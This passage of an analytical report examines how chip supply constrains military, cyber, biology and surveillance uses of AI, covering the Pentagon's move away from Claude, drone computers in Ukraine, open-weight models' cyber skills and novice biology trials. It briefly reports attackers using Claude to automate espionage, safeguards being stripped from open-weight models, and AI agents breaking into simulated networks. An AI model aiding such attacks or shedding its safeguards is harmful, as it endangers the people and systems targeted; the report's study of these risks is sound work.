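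The appeal court's technical argument has some force. Anthropic can't switch off a model already running on a classified network, but it shapes each new version through training, and the military needs new versions. But the same is true of every other developer. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant the law for hostile and deceptive acts, not for openly stated contract terms. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for other contractors. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

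The Pentagon had ordered Claude replaced within 180 days, by September 2. On September 10 its technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved; the rest was due to move by the end of the month. Users of Maven, the military's main system for combining intelligence and choosing targets, had switched months earlier. Michael said that they liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both.

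Michael has an interest in describing the move as a success. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. But the reports it cites on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, so they are weak evidence about the autumn. Switching also carries a risk that a completion rate doesn't measure. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worries that people will keep checking for Claude's errors while the new model makes different ones.

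The government did not apply its demand for unrestricted use in every case. In May, officials said that the White House had let the National Security Agency (NSA) keep using Anthropic's Mythos model, and that a new contract would keep the model away from Americans' data. Contract terms and law decided which model the military could use in this dispute, so new chips would not have changed the outcome.

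### The contracts obtained by The Intercept

In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The Intercept, a US news site, sued for records of the deals and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that all four contracts provide for the company and the Pentagon to share information with each other, so the companies do more than sell finished software.

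In one document described in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), the Pentagon asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it should rarely turn down a military request. OpenAI told Biddle that the document was an early draft and that the signed contract doesn't contain the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that it was the signed version, then withdrew this hours later. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted such a model, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

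In May 2026, the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to put their technology on level 6 and level 7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Maven users had new models within months, but in September a senior official still described wider deployment of frontier models on secret and top secret networks as a plan. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) questioned the deals in a July letter, citing the risk of misuse and the lack of information for Congress and the public.

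### Shortages of classified computing

In spring 2026, US spy agencies had too few Grace Blackwell (GB200) chips to run the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), a reprinted New York Times report, says that those versions require the chips. The Mythos model runs more efficiently on them but can also run on the previous generation, and the White House let the NSA keep Mythos partly to get around the shortage.

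This is the clearest public case of a chip generation determining which model a sensitive user could run. OpenAI has not explained the requirement, but memory may be one reason. A GB200 rack has about 13 terabytes of GPU memory, while a server with eight H100s has 0.64 terabytes.

Hardware was the agencies' immediate limit, largely because they had not set aside enough money in earlier years for data centres with the necessary electricity and liquid cooling. The global shortage of chips was only part of the problem. In May, the White House approved a request for $9 billion, which still needed the consent of Congress, and redirected $800 million for faster purchases. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in $9 billion in about eight days. Even with the money, the agencies would have to wait for cloud companies to build separate classified sites.

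The military ran into a similar problem during the US war with Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven. Stanley said that Maven had supported strikes on 13,000 targets in 38 days and that AI agents had processed 894 million tokens a day. He called computing "a bottleneck" and said the Pentagon was looking for more capacity at every classification level (DefenseScoop, *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation*).

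By commercial standards, 894 million tokens a day is small, about 10,300 per second. In Nvidia's November test with fast agents and a very large model, each GB300 generated 46 tokens per second. At that rate, 225 chips, or just over three racks, could generate all the tokens. The real average load was probably smaller, because most of an agent's tokens are input, which chips process much faster. Peaks could have been several times higher, and the figure may not cover all military use. Even so, Meta's employees use over 2,000 times as many tokens. For the Pentagon, getting computing capacity into accredited data centres before a war starts is a bigger difficulty than the amount it needs.

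Officials and analysts also blame other shortages. Lackey (2026) cites a lack of funding in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. In DefenseScoop's *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in 'potential peril'* (2026), a general warned about neglected networks, which new chips in a data centre would not repair. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026), a retired general said that running out of computing in a war would be "catastrophic".

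Outside the classified networks, the Naval Postgraduate School in California has a recent system, a GB300 rack that it opened in July 2026 for research on weather, oceans, cybersecurity and disaster response, according to *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer* (Edwards, 2026). The rack could run any of the open-weight models discussed so far, but at 40% utilisation it would need more than four years to do the 10²⁵ operations of a large training run.

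The school and Nvidia signed their research agreement in December 2024, 19 months before the system opened and before the GB300 was on sale. CoreWeave already had a Rubin rack working in the month the system opened. Procurement and installation therefore left the school nearly a generation behind, but its research probably doesn't depend on having the latest chip.

### What fits in a drone

A drone can use a model in a distant data centre only while its radio link works, and an enemy can jam the link. To run a model without the link, the drone has to carry its own chip. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Pentagon classified AI push expected to drive demand for rugged embedded computing* notes that military systems also have to cope with demanding environments. Engineers summarise the constraints as size, weight and power. Heat is also a constraint, because nearly all the electricity a chip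 uses turns into heat.

Suppose a small attack drone has a 200-watt-hour battery and draws 600 watts in flight, so it can fly for 20 minutes. A 15-watt computer would shorten the flight by half a minute, and a 130-watt computer by about three and a half minutes. A 1,400-watt GB300 would draw more than twice as much power as the motors, even without its cooling system. Larger drones with petrol engines can power bigger computers.

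Nvidia's Jetson modules put a processor, a GPU and memory on a board small enough to hold in one hand. The table compares three generations: the TX2 (2017), two sizes of Orin (introduced in 2022) and Thor (August 2025). The specifications are Nvidia's. The last two columns give theoretical maximum speeds for two kinds of model, so real speeds are lower.

| Module | Peak rate, dense (trillion per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Power | Large image detector (frames per second) | 8-billion-parameter language model (tokens per second) |
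|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TX2 | 1.3 (16-bit) | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | 7.5–15 W | 5 | 13 |
| Orin NX | 50 (8-bit) | 16 GB | 102 GB/s | 10–25 W | 190 | 23 |
| AGX Orin | 138 (8-bit) | 64 GB | 205 GB/s | 15–60 W | 530 | 46 |
| Thor T5000 | 517 (8-bit) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | 2,000 | 61 |

The image detector is the largest version of YOLOv8, a widely used program that finds and labels objects in pictures. It needs about 258 billion operations per 640-by-640-pixel image. At 5 frames per second, a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour would move more than 5 metres between frames. The smallest version of YOLOv8 needs 8.7 billion operations, so even the TX2 could run it at up to 150 frames per second, which is enough to follow a vehicle that an operator has already picked out.

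A faster chip helps a drone recognise objects from further away. If a camera covers 60 degrees with an image 640 pixels wide, each pixel spans about 0.9 metres at a distance of 500 metres, so a 7-metre tank fills only about 8 pixels. Capturing the tank in equal detail at 1,000 metres takes twice as many pixels in each direction, so the detector has to perform four times as many operations.

The language model takes up 4.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Nvidia advertises 7.5 times as much AI computing for Thor as for the AGX Orin, but this compares Thor's 4-bit arithmetic with the Orin's 8-bit. At 8 bits on both, the gain is 3.8-fold. For generating text it is only 1.3-fold, because memory bandwidth limits the speed. The gain is larger for interpreting images. If an image takes 1,000 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 trillion operations to read it, which would take at least 12 seconds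 on a TX2 and 0.3 seconds on an Orin NX.

No current Jetson has enough memory for the largest models. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits, four times the memory of Jetson Thor. Cost is another obstacle. Thor sold at launch for $2,999 in large orders, about six times the price of a typical small attack drone in Ukraine.

### Chips in the war in Ukraine

Ukrainian officials and outside researchers have found commercial Jetson modules in several Russian drones. Ukraine has an interest in drawing attention to Western parts in Russian weapons, but the recovered modules are physical evidence. Claims about what the drones' software can do are harder to check.

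Investigators found a Jetson TX2 in the Lancet, a Russian attack drone, where it processed images from the camera. Videos from 2023 seemed to show the drone locking on to targets by itself, though observers disagreed about how much the operator still did. The chip was old but adequate for tracking, and software reliability probably limited the drone more than the hardware did.

In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a newer Russian drone with a Chinese-made minicomputer built around a Jetson Orin. The V2U compares what its camera sees with stored images of the terrain, so it can navigate when satellite signals are jammed. The service also said the drone can search for and choose targets on its own. If so, neither law nor doctrine stopped Russia from using such a weapon. There is no reliable public figure for how often the drone picks the right target, so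 software again looks like the main limit.

The standard Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range drone, flies to fixed coordinates. In 2025, Ukrainian officers reported a version with an infrared camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer that could recognise objects in the video, which would let the drone attack a moving vehicle. Russia needed imported chips for this version and obtained them despite sanctions. Jetsons are common robot parts, so middlemen can resell them easily.

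**Ukrainian guidance kits.** Many Ukrainian drones use a simpler method. A person chooses the target on a screen, and a small computer tracks it and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, even if jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures don't come from a controlled trial, but it is plausible that autonomous navigation helps, since jamming is most effective near the target.

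Auterion agreed in 2025 to supply Ukraine with 33,000 drone guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Ukraine said at the time that it could build about 4 million drones a year, so the order would have equipped less than 1% of a year's output. For Ukraine, procurement and production limited the spread of these kits more than chip performance did.

### China's military

The best first-hand evidence on China comes from purchase records and research papers, and much of it is several years old. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology identified 97 AI chips by model in Chinese military purchase records from 2020. US companies such as Nvidia, Xilinx and Intel had designed nearly all of them. Chinese suppliers could easily buy small numbers of such chips at the time, so supply was not yet a serious limit. These records predate the export controls of 2022, so they are weak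 evidence about supply since then.

In 2024, researchers at institutes linked to the Chinese military described ChatBIT, a military question-answering model built from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. At 16 bits each, its parameters take up 26 GB, so one A100 could run it. The team added only about 100,000 military dialogues, which suggests that suitable data was scarcer than computing power. Meta's licence banned military use, but Meta had no way to enforce the ban once anyone could download the model. The paper describes an experiment and doesn't show that Chinese forces used ChatBIT in operations.

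### Faster adoption and limits on autonomous weapons

People who want faster adoption argue that a military with outdated AI will lose to one with better AI. Hegseth's January strategy, quoted by Singh (2026) in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, called for systems whose parts the military can replace "at commercial velocity". Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, since any developer can fall behind within months. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to letting a supplier keep control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on.

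The argument for using several suppliers is convincing whatever one thinks of Anthropic's restrictions, because having more than one protects the military from technical failures as well as disputes. The arms-race argument is weaker because, as Singh points out, nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is ahead, and those who publish the numbers profit from them.

Supporters of limits on autonomous weapons stress reliability and responsibility. If a system identified each of the 13,000 targets in Iran with 99% accuracy and nobody checked its work, about 130 strikes would hit the wrong target. The actual error rate is unknown, and the Pentagon has not explained precisely how AI helped to find targets. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. The Pentagon's 2023 directive does not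 ban autonomous weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

Human review is more practical in a data centre than in a jammed drone. The strikes on Iran averaged 342 targets a day. If checking each one took an hour, 43 people working eight-hour shifts could do it, so speed alone is a poor reason to leave people out. Once a drone has lost its link, nobody can review its target. Its operator must either approve a particular target in advance, as with the Ukrainian guidance kits, or let the software select one. Supporters of autonomy can argue that a drone that aborts whenever it loses contact is easy to defeat. The dispute is therefore sharpest over drones that search for targets after losing contact. Better chips make these drones cheaper to build but don't make their target selection lawful.

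Oversight has not grown as fast as use. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon office in charge of the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. In November, after the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office the Super Intelligence Office, spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

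## Cyber operations, biology and surveillance

Outside the military, computing is already a small part of the cost of many sensitive uses. A long attempt by an AI agent to break into a practice network costs about $1 to $85, and analysing a day of low-resolution video from one camera costs about 50 cents. A new chip generation matters most to people who want to repeat such tasks thousands of times, and least when the hard part of the work happens in a laboratory.

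### Open-weight models and cyber skills

Hackers who rent a closed model don't need their own chips, but they depend on a company that can monitor them and cut off their access. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which attackers had used Claude to automate 80–90% of their operations, according to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of research on AI hacking skills. With an open-weight model, attackers can remove the safeguards and work unobserved on chips they own or rent.

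The best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by 6 to 7 months in cyber skills, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026). On a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead with 171. Stewart cautions that some scores come from only a few tests.

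The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, have made similar comparisons. AISI tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2, for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and CAISI assessed the same model. AISI addressed the question again in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
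|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (March and April 2026) | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | about 5 months |

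Open-weight models therefore trail the frontier in cyber skill by at least the four months that Epoch AI found for general capability. The lag shrank from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025 and has since roughly held steady. Meanwhile, the models that anyone can download have become more skilled. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen in its testing. Defenders then had roughly half a year to prepare before an open-weight model reached a similar level.

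These comparisons can't show how much of the lag comes from a shortage of chips. Faster chips could shorten the lag if open-weight developers got them, or lengthen it if only closed-model developers did.

### What a larger run-time budget buys

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (AISI, March 2026) tested how agents performed with different limits on the number of tokens they could use. The main test was a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into completely. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of completed steps by up to 59%, and progress had not levelled off at 100 million. Better models made a larger difference. At 10 million tokens, GPT-4o from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 completed 9.8.

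*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a larger effect on a different measure, the time horizon, which is how long human experts need for tasks that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours, which rose to 10.5 hours when the testers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. The time horizon of new models has recently doubled every 5.7 months, so the extra attempts and tokens had the same effect as about ten months of progress. Some of that gain may be luck, because only the failed tasks got another try.

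An attacker can already afford such budgets. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into its simulated network. At the developers' own prices, a 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of the four. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck, so cheaper tokens alone would not have taken it much further. The simulated networks had no defenders, so real ones may be harder to attack.

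Price matters more when an attacker wants to search through a lot of software. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the same money would pay for ten times as many attempts. Software companies would pay the same lower price to look for flaws to repair, and they can also respond by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

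### Polls of cyber incidents

Epoch AI and Ipsos polled US adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident, according to Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*. Claude Fable 5 came out around the time of the first poll, so this is some evidence against a sudden wave of AI-assisted crime against individuals.

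Small increases could have escaped notice. Another poll in the series, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), had 2,015 respondents. If two polls of that size each found that about 10% of adults had experienced an incident, the difference between them would have a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, or about 4 million adults, at the 90% confidence level that Epoch AI uses.

Polls of individuals also miss several kinds of harm:

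- **Attacks on organisations.** Officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency say that attacks on water systems have risen several fold and now aim more at disruption than at ransom, as Phillips (2026) reports in *How foreign hackers could 'crumble' America by targeting one essential utility*. A resident whose tap still works would have nothing to tell a pollster.
- **The size of losses.** Scam victims in the US lost an estimated $68 billion in 2025, according to Ash (2026), in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health*. If criminals took twice as much from the same number of people, the share of victims would stay the same.
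- **Intrusions that nobody notices.** Spies try to stay hidden, and a person whose data they copy from a company's server may never find out.

Survey results also depend on the wording of the question. In Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026), about nine in ten US adults had encountered a cyberattack or an attempted scam, but only 17% had lost money to one. The first figure has little room to rise. Police records can't replace polls, because few people go to the police. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 28% said they had reported a scam to local or state authorities and 15% to federal ones.

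The polls also came before what some security specialists call "Black October", a rush of disclosures of critical software flaws. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) says the cyber risks of AI began to materialise then, but regards the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. Disclosures don't measure successful attacks, and defenders also use AI to find flaws. Attacks on water systems have risen, but this doesn't show that AI caused the rise. The evidence is consistent with growing harm to organisations and little change for individuals, but it isn't yet enough to separate the effect of AI from other causes, let alone the effect of cheaper chips.

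### Biological models need little computing

The best-known AI model in biology, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. It trained on 128 TPU cores for about 11 days, which Epoch AI estimates took about 3 × 10²¹ operations. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a much larger model trained on DNA sequences. It has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The table compares both with a large language model, assuming that an H100 reaches 40% utilisation and rents for $3 an hour.

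| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | 2,100 | $6,300 |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 million | $4.7 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 27 million | $80 million |

Eight H100s could repeat AlphaFold 2's training in 11 days for $6,300. GB200s, with their higher performance per dollar, would lower the cost to about $3,600, which would hardly change who could afford it. For a model like Evo 2, the saving would be about $2 million, enough to matter to a university. But Evo 2's developers published the weights, so most users never pay for the training.

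In biology, data is often scarcer than compute. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and better chips could not have replaced that data. Biological models also need little compute to train, which makes them hard to regulate with training-compute thresholds. A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold, but AlphaFold 2 would not have. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

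### How much AI helps non-experts in biology

A separate worry is that general language models could explain laboratory work to people with no training in it. The models do very well on written tasks. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and other organisations published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory problems correctly. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. In a small trial that Anthropic reported a month later, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with help from Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for plans written with only the internet.

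Laboratory results were much less impressive. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of standard virology procedures in summer 2025. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. These percentages represent four people and five, too few to show which group was more likely to finish. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the true effect could be anything from a modest reduction to making success 2.6 times as likely.

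The trial suggests that a lack of practical skill held novices back more than a lack of information. An attacker also has to obtain equipment and biological supplies, and many companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the sequence. Faster chips do not directly affect access to either skill or materials.

The same limits apply to legitimate research. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. With a faster chip, the team could have generated more designs, but it would still have had to make and test each one.

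The trial's main weakness is its age, since the best models now score more than 20 points higher than o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model that can watch a novice through a camera and correct mistakes might help far more than written answers did, although today's models still misread pictures. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models in its comparison.

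Scientists already use general-purpose AI models. Epoch AI found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold. Lack of access to computing is evidently not keeping most biologists from using AI.

### The cost of watching one camera

Paying guards $15 an hour to watch one camera around the clock would cost $360 a day, or $36 per camera if each guard watched ten screens.

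Suppose instead that a language model with 8 billion parameters reads the video in one-minute clips and gives a very short answer about each, such as whether anyone has climbed a fence. By the earlier calculation, reading one clip at 320 by 320 pixels and two frames per second takes about 166 trillion operations, including the vision encoder's share. For the 1,440 clips in a day, the chip time is:

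operations = 1,440 × 166 trillion = 2.4 × 10¹⁷

time on an H100 = 2.4 × 10¹⁷ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) = about 600 seconds

One H100 could therefore keep up with more than 140 cameras. The table compares it with a GB200, again at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. In this example, the H100 rents for $3 an hour and the GB200 for $4.30, which reflects Epoch AI's data showing that the GB200 has 1.76 times the H100's performance per dollar.

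| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Small video (320 × 320): chip time per camera per day | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Small video: cost per camera per day | $0.50 | $0.29 |
| Small video: 10,000 cameras for a year | $1.8 million | $1.0 million |
| Sharper video (1280 × 720): chip time per camera per day | 2.7 hours | 1.1 hours |
| Sharper video: cost per camera per day | $8.10 | $4.60 |
| Sharper video: 10,000 cameras for a year | $29 million | $17 million |

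The newer generation cuts the cost by 43%. For low-resolution video, the saving is trivial compared with what a city pays for cameras, cables and staff. For sharper video, which an operator needs to make out details at a distance, the saving could determine whether a large network is affordable. Software that skips the hours without movement can save more.

Simpler tasks, such as picking out people and vehicles, have long needed little compute. The smallest version of YOLOv8 would need less than four seconds of H100 time to process a day of video at two frames per second. Many cameras can do this on a small built-in chip. Large models add the ability to answer a new question about the video in plain words, without anyone training a new detector.

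Errors also limit a large camera network. Ten thousand cameras produce 14.4 million one-minute clips a day. If the model wrongly flagged one clip in a thousand, staff would have 14,400 false alarms to check each day. At a minute each, checking them would take 30 people a full working day.

### France's Olympic trial

France tested automated video analysis around the 2024 Paris Olympics, under a law it had passed in May 2023. Police and transport operators could use software to look for eight kinds of events, including abandoned objects, fires and dangerous crowding. The law banned facial recognition and any use of biometric data, and it required a person to decide what to do about each alert.

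An official evaluation committee found that the software's accuracy varied widely by task. In the railway company SNCF's tests with abandoned objects, 62% of 270 alerts were false and staff considered only 21 useful. Today's models would probably do better, but more computing power would not have solved the operators' main problem in 2024.

The legal basis for the trial expired in March 2025. A month later, France's Constitutional Council struck down an extension to 2027 because parliament had attached it to a bill on a different subject. The government then proposed another extension in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

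Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from identifying people in public in real time by their faces or other biometric features, with exceptions such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Those exceptions normally require approval from a judge or an independent authority. Cheaper chips make it easier for an agency to break these rules, and they matter more in countries where the law restrains the state less.

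### Where computing limits use most

Computing power limits surveillance most, cyber operations second and biology least. Each additional camera costs as much to analyse as the one before, so an agency with a fixed computing budget could cover about 1.8 times as many cameras with GB200s as with H100s. A hacker can use one working attack against many targets, and usually gains more from a better model than from cheaper tokens. In biology, a person who lacks the skill or the materials gains little from a better model or cheaper tokens.

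This ranking covers the cost of using models but not the cost of training them. The largest gains in cyber skills came from frontier models that only a few companies could afford to train, so chips matter more to cyber operations than the price of an attack suggests.

The order of the first two is uncertain. AISI's agents were still making progress at 100 million tokens, and a government that ran thousands of them at once might be limited mainly by its supply of chips. In Europe, the law restricts many kinds of surveillance before cost does. Biology's last place is more certain, but the best evidence for it is a single trial with models from 2025. If newer models or automated laboratories can make up for a novice's lack of skill, access to AI would matter much more in biology, though the cost of computing might still be a minor obstacle.
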